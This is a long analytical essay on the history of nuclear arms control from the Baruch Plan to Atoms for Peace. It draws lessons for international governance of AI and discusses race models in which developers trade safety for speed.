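The Acheson-Lilienthal Report first considered letting each state run its own atomic industry if it promised not to make bombs and admitted inspectors. It rejected this because peaceful and military work were so closely linked that inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and guess what the operators intended. The inspectors would need to be excellent scientists, but few such scientists would want to work as policemen, and without research of their own they would fall behind the people they were watching. A large force of foreign inspectors would annoy Americans as much as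 anyone. Each state would also still own plants that it could turn to weapons, so suspicion of a rival would be enough reason to start a secret programme.

The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from states. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that made fissile material, and do research on both weapons and power. States could run power stations and laboratories under licence, using fuel that the authority supplied. Inspectors would no longer have to judge a government's intentions, because mining its own uranium would break the rules whatever it wanted the ore for.

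The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no state could gain a great advantage by seizing those on its own soil. The consultants estimated that a state that seized them anyway would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other states could use that year to stop it, by conventional war if necessary.

This was an ingenious answer to the problem of intent, but two of its technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants thought the authority could "denature" fuel by adding another isotope, so that it would still run a reactor but would be very hard to use in a bomb. They admitted that the method was not foolproof, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that it does not work. Uranium ore was also more abundant than they believed. Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that this had made control of the mines unworkable by the 1950s. An authority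 founded in 1946 would have had to rely more on watching plants and reactors, the kind of inspection the consultants had hoped to avoid.

### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's answer

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the new commission, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. His plan, presented on 14 June 1946, kept the international authority they had proposed but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. It also added penalties for any state that made a bomb or seized a plant. Punishment would be "immediate, swift, and sure", and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

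Acheson's committee and the consultants had unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable. They thought absolute security was unattainable and saw their plan as a warning system. Baruch told the commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate", and he believed that the warning might be as short as three months.

The veto clause offended Moscow and gained the United States very little. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, publicly pointed out that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the other members could go to war without a Security Council vote. The United States had itself insisted on a veto in 1945, because its leaders would not let anyone else order American troops into action.

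Baruch deserves less blame for the order of steps. Zaidi and Dafoe consider his plan one-sided partly because it began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Americans could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn. But the consultants had already called control of raw materials the essential first step, and they too had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. They had discussed stages only reluctantly, after Bush, Conant and Groves insisted.

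On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and then work out how to check compliance. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

| Plan | What the United States would give up, and when | What the Soviet Union would give up, and when |
|---|---|---|
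| Acheson-Lilienthal | Some theoretical information during the talks; plants and know-how as the authority took over each activity; bombs late, with no date | Control of its uranium at the start; its bomb programme once the plan took effect |
| Baruch | The same, in a similar order; also its veto over punishment | The same, in a similar order; also its veto over punishment |
| Gromyko | The right to make bombs at once; all existing bombs within three months | The right to make bombs at once, with checks to follow later |

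Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both its progress and its supplies before the United States gave up anything comparable. Gromyko wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

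Baruch nevertheless promised that the United States would eliminate its entire stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). But Soviet leaders had to take that promise on trust, and the Americans tested bombs at Bikini in July 1946, during the talks.

### The vote and the collapse

Gromyko told the commission in July that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. A scientific committee reported in the autumn that it saw no technical reason why control could not work, but it did not address whether control was politically feasible.

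Drawing on Stalin's papers, the historian David Holloway shows in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the Soviet position then shifted a little. On 12 October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his government was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin's permission to propose permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system. Stalin agreed within two days.

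At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based on Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto effectively blocked it. Baruch and his team resigned.

Diplomats kept talking for almost three more years. The Soviets came to accept periodic inspection of declared plants but proposed almost nothing to deal with hidden ones, which were the Americans' main worry. In May 1948 the commission reported an impasse. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the talks that November.

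### Weighing the explanations

The best-supported explanation is that the Soviet Union was determined to have a bomb. Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He and Molotov followed the talks closely, but Holloway warns that this does not mean they thought agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to prevent any political gain from the American atomic monopoly. Gromyko said that Stalin would never have agreed to stop building a bomb of his own. He was speaking forty years later, but he had little reason to invent this, since it undercuts the proposal he had presented himself.

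Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The American army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and officials counted on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet forces. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last for years. Groves usually predicted twenty years, while Bush and Conant predicted three or four. Officials who accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to hurry.

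Spying and domestic politics explain less of the failure. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in early 1946 made Americans more protective of the bomb's "secret", but historians disagree about how much it changed policy towards Moscow. It also cannot explain why Stalin refused. Domestic politics helps to explain Baruch's appointment. The scientists who had lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy had less time to examine the international plan. The law they helped to pass in 1946 barred the government from sharing industrial atomic information abroad until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed. A treaty acceptable to Stalin would therefore have been hard to get approved in Washington.

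Baruch's stand on the veto gave the Soviets an easy reason to refuse. His successors could have dropped it without losing much, but a larger difficulty would have remained. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb Soviet atomic plants and how weak the country was after the war. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

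They conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Success would have needed a much more drastic change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor, or two powers roughly equal in both nuclear and conventional arms.

### Was there a lost chance?

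Some writers think the United States missed a real opportunity. Stimson proposed in September 1945 that Washington approach Moscow directly and offer to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy if the Soviets refrained from building a bomb. Truman consulted Britain and Canada first, which may have looked to Stalin like a conspiracy. Joseph Lieberman, in *The Scorpion and the Tarantula* (1970), suggested that if the Americans had also accepted Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence, Stalin might have admitted foreign inspectors. Wu calls this a hypothesis that nobody could then prove or disprove.

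Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official, pointed to a smaller missed opportunity. In 1947 the Soviets proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". American negotiators could have moved the argument away from the Security Council veto by asking which cases those were.

Oppenheimer also thought his own side had made mistakes. In 1948 he called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer", but criticised Washington for relying on United Nations forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders at the highest level. Yet by mid-1947 he had himself asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

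Lieberman's version is hard to accept because Soviet evidence shows that Stalin's crash programme had already begun by September 1945. A chance is more plausible in 1944, when Bohr proposed early consultation and the Soviet programme was still tiny. Even then, Stalin would have needed assurance that Britain and the United States would not keep the bomb for themselves, and Roosevelt and Churchill intended to keep it. Bechhoefer's case is stronger but more modest, since a better exchange over voting might have kept the talks useful without producing a treaty.

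Others wanted to impose control by force. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and Bertrand Russell, later the main force behind the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, called for the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a strike could have worked, because the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of the targets were. A strike would probably also have started a general war in which the Soviet army overran much of Europe.

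### What writers on AI take from 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study with AI and other powerful technologies in mind. They draw nine lessons:

1. In a crisis, proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy.
2. People support or oppose international control for very different reasons, and they change their minds.
3. "Realists", who think first of national power, may support control, and their support may be essential.
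4. Secrecy and security will be central to the debate.
5. Public opinion will have a powerful effect on it.
6. Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents may call them politically naive.
7. Governments mostly muddle through, with short-term aims and poor information.
8. A workable agreement is hard to reach.
9. Trying to cooperate carries strategic, diplomatic, political and technological risks.

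The first lesson has the clearest support in the record, since the government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world officially offered to give it up. The third lesson helps explain why that offer was so fragile. Byrnes, Truman and Baruch all backed international control at some point, but none was strongly committed to it. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates look for officials close to retirement, such as Stimson, who can pursue an idealistic policy at little personal risk.

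They also warn that the episode is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore advise readers to study how people formed beliefs and made decisions, and to put less weight on the fact that the plan failed. The warning slightly conflicts with their verdict that failure was overdetermined, unless they mean a very large shock, like the death of Stalin. They acknowledge that their evidence is uneven, because historians know much more about the American side.

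In 2025, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, drew on the episode to warn that rivals will reject terms that lock in the leader's advantage. This advice is sound but hard for a leader to follow, because the leading state has the most to hand over and will want proof first that its rivals are complying. Baruch could at least have offered a date for ending bomb production, or a halt to production during the survey of uranium. A country leading in AI could similarly offer to limit its most advanced work from the day inspections of its rivals began.

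Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) use the 1946 plans as a model for joint control of AI. An international body like the one the consultants proposed would own the largest computing centres and do the most dangerous research itself, while states and companies used its results under licence. Anyone who trained a very large model elsewhere would break the rules, whatever the model was for, so inspectors would not have to judge a developer's intentions, which is nearly impossible. But the failure of denaturing is a reason for caution, because the international body would need to know which models were safe to hand out, and people might later find ways to make a supposedly safe one dangerous.

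Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, asks in Summerscales's article, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" He means that people can see a threat but do not yet know its implications. If the comparison is exact, it is less hopeful than it sounds, because Stalin had already ordered a Soviet bomb by then.

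## Did the arms race drive itself, or did people choose it?

Baruch and Gromyko each wanted the other side to give something up first. After their talks failed, the United States and the Soviet Union built nearly all of the roughly 70,000 warheads that existed in 1986, a number no government had set out to reach. Some people think the race drove itself, because each side had to respond to whatever the other did. Others think officials, generals and scientists chose it step by step and could have chosen differently.

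### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds. This can happen even when neither state wants a war. If a government buys bombers to deter an attack, its neighbour can see the bombers but can't be sure of their purpose, so it has to plan for the worst. The neighbour then buys more bombers of its own, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

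Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is severe when attack is easier than defence and defensive weapons look just like offensive ones. Nuclear weapons could in principle make it mild, because a state that can still retaliate with them after being attacked is fairly safe but can't win a war. A few hundred weapons able to survive an attack might then be enough for each side. Missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in the ground revive the dilemma, because their owner might be tempted to strike first.

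### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and a Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, put the same idea into two equations. If x and y are the arms of the two sides, then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

In Richardson's model, the rate at which each side's arms grow is k times the rival's arms, minus a times its own arms because arms are expensive, plus a constant g. Richardson called g grievance, and it adds to the growth even if the rival has no arms.

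If the two sides start level they stay level, and each one's arms change at the rate (k − a)x + g. As long as k is smaller than a, growth stops when x reaches g/(a − k). Take a = 0.5 and g = 3, with time in years and arms in any unit:

| k | Yearly change in each side's arms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 − 0.3x | Each side settles at 10 |
| 0.4 | 3 − 0.1x | Each side settles at 30 |
| 0.6 | 3 + 0.1x | No ceiling: from zero, about 52 after ten years and 192 after twenty |

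Doubling k from 0.2 to 0.4 triples the final arsenals, even though neither side's grievance has grown. When k exceeds 0.5, fear of the rival outweighs the expense and the arsenals grow without limit.

The equations also show what one side's goodwill would achieve. If k is 0.4 and one side drops its grievance to zero, that side settles at about 13 and its rival at about 17, roughly half of what each would otherwise have had. If k is 0.6, dropping the grievance only slows the growth.

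Richardson applied the runaway case of his equations to the years before 1914. The combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increase grew almost linearly with the total, as his equations predict. The fit is impressive, but it rests on only four increases, and many other curves would pass close to four points.

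The model leaves out most of what people argue about in the nuclear arms race. It treats arms as a single quantity, so it cannot represent a new kind of weapon. It assumes that each side knows what the other has. It also fixes a, k and g, so no government can change its mind. Richardson knew this, and described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

Washington seems to have made a deliberate choice at least once. The American stockpile fell from a peak of about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 23,000 in 1986, while the Soviet stockpile grew from about 8,000 to about 40,000. If k were fixed, the American total should have risen too. A defender of the model could say that a had gone up because Washington had come to see more warheads as a waste, but that amounts to saying that people chose.

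### The hydrogen bomb decision

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, started a secret argument in Washington about how to respond. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, described the argument in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* in 1975, after the government had declassified the main report. According to York, Teller and Lawrence's allies included Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

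The commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer. They met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme. Some of their reasons were technical. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, and finding one that did might take many tests. They still thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Once designers knew how to ignite the fuel, they could make the bomb as powerful as they liked by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. The committee expected a blast some hundreds of times that of existing bombs, and concluded that nobody could use such a weapon on military targets alone.

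These were not disarmers. In the same report they asked for more fissile material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield.

Six committee members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority statement that "a super bomb should never be produced". They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from starting their own, and that if the Russians used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought the United States might set an example of limits on total war by holding back. At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer said that the committee had not meant its opposition to be permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he then had to agree that the statement "opposed the program" and not only a crash effort.

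Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority statement in stronger language, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they also proposed that other nations pledge not to build it either. The full committee took them to mean that American restraint should depend on the Soviet answer. Their own text is less clear, because if the bomb is wrong on principle, it is wrong whatever the Soviets decide.

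In November, Lilienthal (1949) sent President Truman the five commissioners' views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against building the bomb "at this time". Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

The five men shared a surprising number of premises. They thought the Russians could probably develop the hydrogen bomb in about the same time as the Americans, and that if both went ahead the arms race would intensify "in a new way". They accepted that by 1956 hydrogen bombs might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than fission bombs built with the same effort. They even thought the weapon might leave America more exposed than Russia, because a ship could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft.

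They disagreed about what would happen if the United States held back. Dean thought that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and shake Western Europe's confidence without any good effect on the Kremlin. Smyth replied, in effect, that it would be easier for Truman to reverse a decision not to build the bomb than a decision to build it. Lilienthal worried about his own country, where people already saw atomic weapons as a cheap and easy answer to every security problem.

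The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the weapon. Strauss argued in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that the United States had to be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". This is close to Richardson's k, which measures how strongly one side's arms respond to the other's, except that here the response was to a forecast of arms. Boaz Barak, on Windows on Theory, says that inflated estimates of Soviet capabilities helped the bomb's advocates. The commissioners' forecast was not far off, though, since the Soviet Union followed the Americans by one to three years.

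The secret got out on 1 November, when a senator mentioned the bomb on television. Truman referred the question to Dean Acheson, the defence secretary Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. The three met with him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that when he began to explain his doubts, Truman interrupted to say that with so much talk in Congress and elsewhere he had little choice but to go ahead.

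That day Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, announced that he had told the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In a private letter to Lilienthal, Truman (1950) gave a more modest instruction, to assess whether the bomb was technically feasible. Officials had already warned that such a programme might prejudge the larger question of whether to have the weapon. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of strategy that Truman ordered the same day, quotes the warning. Their concern was justified, as Truman approved preparations for production within six weeks.

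In 1950, calculations by Ulam and others showed that the hydrogen bomb design under debate would not work, because the fuel would not burn as Teller had hoped. The design that ended Oppenheimer's objections came only in 1951. The government therefore chose to fund the search for a workable design before anyone had found one, rather than reluctantly following a technical breakthrough.

### Could both sides have agreed not to test?

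Unlike the Baruch Plan, Fermi and Rabi's pledge needed no inspectors. Nobody could rely on a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and the Americans had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from radioactive dust in the air. The commissioners believed the United States could detect a thermonuclear test too. If the Soviets broke the pledge, the Americans would probably know, and they would have atomic bombs for retaliation while they developed their own hydrogen bomb.

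But a state could do the calculations and stockpile materials in secret, then test when it was ready, leaving the honest side some years behind. York thought the United States could have accepted that risk. In November 1952 it exploded a 500-kiloton fission bomb, more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With such weapons, he argued, it could have waited for a Soviet test and then responded without serious danger. The summary printed above his article calls the committee's opposition "basically correct".

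It is harder to say whether Stalin would have signed. He had put a group of physicists to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1948, so the Soviet programme did not begin as a response to Truman. Andrei Sakharov, a member of that group, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident and had no reason to flatter American hawks, so his testimony counts heavily against the majority's hope that setting an example would be enough.

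It counts for less against Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a mutual pledge, which would have given Stalin something in return but was never offered to him. Even Dean and Strauss, who were ready to build the bomb, wanted to talk to Moscow first, but Truman went ahead without doing so. In 1952 Vannevar Bush and a panel under Oppenheimer proposed delaying the first American hydrogen bomb test to seek a ban, but the government held it on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. Fear of the Soviet Union made an American hydrogen bomb likely, but Truman could still have made an offer first.

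### The missile gap

Truman feared a weapon that the Soviet Union was in fact developing, but in the late 1950s American officials responded to Soviet missiles that did not exist.

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead between continents, in August 1957, and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. A month later, an expert committee warned President Eisenhower that American bombers might soon be vulnerable to a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, recalled that the US Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade.

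| Date and source | ICBMs |
|---|---|
| 1958, air force and CIA forecast of the Soviet force in 1960–61 | Several hundred |
| September 1961, revised American estimate of the Soviet force | 10 to 25 launchers |
| 1961, Ellsberg's later account of the Soviet force | 4 |
| 1961, American force | About 40 |

The figure of four comes from Ellsberg's memoir. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who study global risks, repeat it in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The higher range comes from the declassified estimate, so four may be only the missiles that analysts had located. On either count, America had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

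Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had helped cause the American overestimate of Soviet missiles by boasting that his factories turned them out "like sausages". The American army and navy doubted the high estimates, but they were competing with the air force for money, and their doubts stayed secret. A few years earlier, American analysts had similarly expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers. The United States built up a fleet of about 2,500 planes while the Soviet Union made 93 of the type that had caused most of the alarm.

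The missile gap scare did more to raise the number of American missiles than to speed their arrival. Belfield and Ruhl blame it for hastening the arrival of ICBMs, which goes a little too far, because Eisenhower had given the first American ICBM the highest priority in 1955, before anyone spoke of a gap. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and his administration deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after learning that the gap did not exist.

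Mistaken American fear helped produce a real Soviet build-up. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet diplomat told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union would never let itself be treated like that again. By about 1970, it had more ICBMs than the United States.

### Laboratories, services and contractors

York came to think that the United States had usually moved first because it was richer and better at making things. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970) he blamed weapons enthusiasts in industry, the laboratories and the services, who saw each new Soviet success as a reason to buy what they already wanted to build. His account has authority because he had been one of them, though people who change sides sometimes exaggerate the faults of their former colleagues.

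Donald MacKenzie studied the history of missile guidance in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). Between the 1950s and the 1980s, missiles went from missing their targets by a mile or more to missing by a few hundred feet. MacKenzie interviewed the designers of the guidance systems and found that they had to win support for accuracy, which did not improve through engineering skill alone. The air force wanted to hit Soviet missile silos and paid for precision, while the navy at first wanted to threaten cities from submarines and needed much less of it. A different balance of power among these organisations could have produced different missiles, and it is the accurate ones that make the security dilemma worse.

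Academic advisers had interests too. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) describes a new book of the same name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson. According to Wilson, experts advised the government and campaigned publicly for arms control while working privately for weapons-makers. He says they favoured developing weapons without deploying them, which kept research funded. That would explain why some of them opposed particular weapons but hardly ever the research, though it does not show that their advice was wrong.

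The size of the Minuteman force is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that the arms race had domestic causes, because it had very little to do with Soviet strength. According to the journalist David Halberstam, White House advisers told Kennedy that about 450 missiles would be as effective as the 950 then planned. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered".

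However, domestic pressure does not explain the timing well. Teller had wanted a hydrogen bomb since 1942 but failed for seven years to get a large programme for it. He got one five months after the Soviet test. Fear of a rival made the government willing to spend, and those who stood to gain from new weapons then had a large say in how much it bought. On this view the race did not drive itself, but without the Soviet Union its promoters would have had a much weaker case.

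### A model of an AI race

Roberto Tallarita thinks that some of the same dynamics make it extremely likely that people will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if it is feasible. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to analyse such a race mathematically.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity towards one another, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

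Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and one team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the change adds ε to the risk of ruin. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety of 1/2, and five teams each choose 1/5.

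The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and when there are many teams, the winner is unlikely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and the relative importance of ability (µ) increased to 4, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five.

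Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is safest in their model, because a team that does not know where it stands has less reason to gamble. When everyone knows everything, the leader is only as cautious as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety of 0.3. Better information would have calmed people down during the missile gap, but that does not contradict the model, because every team in the model is racing and the Soviet Union in 1958 was not. Information also helps in the model if it shows the leader that nobody is close.

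These percentages depend on made-up units, so only their ranking is meaningful. The model also assumes that the race happens once and has a known finish. *IAEA Solution* (2022) criticises models of this kind as static, and finds that a leader can sometimes secure restraint by sharing part of its technology, depending on how far behind the laggard is.

People in a laboratory behave a little like Richardson's states. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the ceiling from 60 to 90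 percent made no difference, and players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices.

In the fullest version of the analysis, a player whose rival had just chosen the unsafe option had about 80 percent higher odds of choosing it too. Falling behind seemed to push people the same way, but that result was statistically weak and disappeared in one version of the analysis. These findings were exploratory, and the setbacks hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would also harm people who hadn't. Still, the experiment suggests that a rival's behavior may affect people more than the size of the danger does.

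### Is there an AI race, and who says so?

Belfield and Ruhl wrote about the missile gap as a warning to people who work on AI. Their other example is the race against a German bomb, though they accept that the American scientists were right to race given what they knew in 1942. They worry that clever, well-meaning people will again convince themselves they are in a race when no one else is racing. They say this mistake is easier to make with AI because a country can fake progress in software more easily than in missiles, and others may then spend heavily to match progress that never happened.

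Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race can do harm even before there is one, because it makes caution look like losing and cooperation look naive, and may prompt a rival to start competing. They asked researchers to describe AI development as a shared undertaking instead. That seems right, but a defence ministry worried about how many chips its rival has would not be reassured by researchers changing their language.

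Washington has moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* quotes the proposal and opposes it. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

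In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies like these are misdirecting AI policy, though she does not reject them all. She thinks the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, is a useful comparison for the heads of AI companies, who each decide alone whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harm on a vast scale. In her view, the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A rushed wartime project like Groves's, which spent enormous sums to save time, provides neither.

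Other critics think the label fits badly. The Manhattan Project ended with a bomb, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that AI has no comparable endpoint. The country that gains most may be the one that uses AI well in its factories and armed forces, regardless of who trains the best model first. The former deputy energy secretary Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, accepts that there is a race but notes that private firms are running it. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* objects on constitutional grounds to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science. It argues that the Manhattan Project built a government-owned weapon for a war Congress had declared, while the Genesis Mission enriches private partners and treats doubters as naive about the enemy.

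Critics could reply that the United States and China are competing whatever anyone calls it. In 2022, Belfield and Ruhl could point to a comfortable American lead and describe some warnings of an "AI gap" as froth. According to Raschka, China's best open-weight model is now only months behind the best public closed models. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China is the country following the Manhattan Project's example, by investing steadily in talent and research. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI backed a slowdown in frontier development, but President Trump dismissed the idea. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to nuclear-news' *Trump rejects AI giants’ warnings of existential threat* (2026), which reposts a story from the Russian state broadcaster RT.

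This reply is right that the competition is real, but competition can be more or less intense, and some of the people who stress it have something to gain. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Transformer also reports evidence that the race story is wrong about what China wants from AI. York would have recognised the pattern. But a threat can be real even when lobbyists benefit from it, as the hydrogen bomb showed.

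The case for racing is usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the rival's choice isn't fixed, because racing makes the rival more likely to race. The nuclear record partly supports this. Stalin's physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman decided whether to pursue one, so American restraint could not have stopped them from starting. But the great Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s came after the American one, and partly because of it. To learn which case China resembles, the American government could ask Beijing what limits on AGI development it would accept if the United States accepted the same ones, a question Truman never put to Stalin about the hydrogen bomb.

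## How far was the nuclear arms race later brought under control?

From the 1960s, Truman's successors negotiated limits with Moscow. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a motive to stress the danger, but many officials shared his worry. By 1975, seven states had built or exploded a nuclear device, and nine have nuclear weapons today.

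The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, and no state has exploded one in war since August 1945. These results challenge the claim that a technology can't be governed once it exists. Defenders of that claim might reply that governance had little to do with the results, because most states never wanted the bomb and the Cold War ended for other reasons.

### Atoms for Peace

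In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. Under the 1946 plans, an international authority would have owned the world's uranium mines. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal was much less demanding and let every state keep its bombs, which made it easier for Moscow to accept. The agency, the IAEA, began work in Vienna in 1957.

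The agency never distributed much fuel, because governments preferred to deal with each other directly, and inspection became its main tool for restraining states. A state under inspection reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the reports with what they find, and use seals and cameras to detect anyone moving material between visits. They can't confiscate anything, but if a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

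Eisenhower wanted to spread nuclear technology as well as restrain it. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, finds that Eisenhower also hoped to make the technology legitimate despite its risks, turn public attention from bombs to peaceful uses, and shape the new world order. Promoting the technology also helped India carry out its 1974 nuclear test. Canada had given India a research reactor, the United States had supplied heavy water for it, and India had promised to use it peacefully. India took the plutonium for the test from that reactor and called the explosion peaceful.

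But few states would have admitted inspectors without getting something in return. Several leading figures of the 1950s thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading anyway. In Röhrlich's account, states adopted the controls they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

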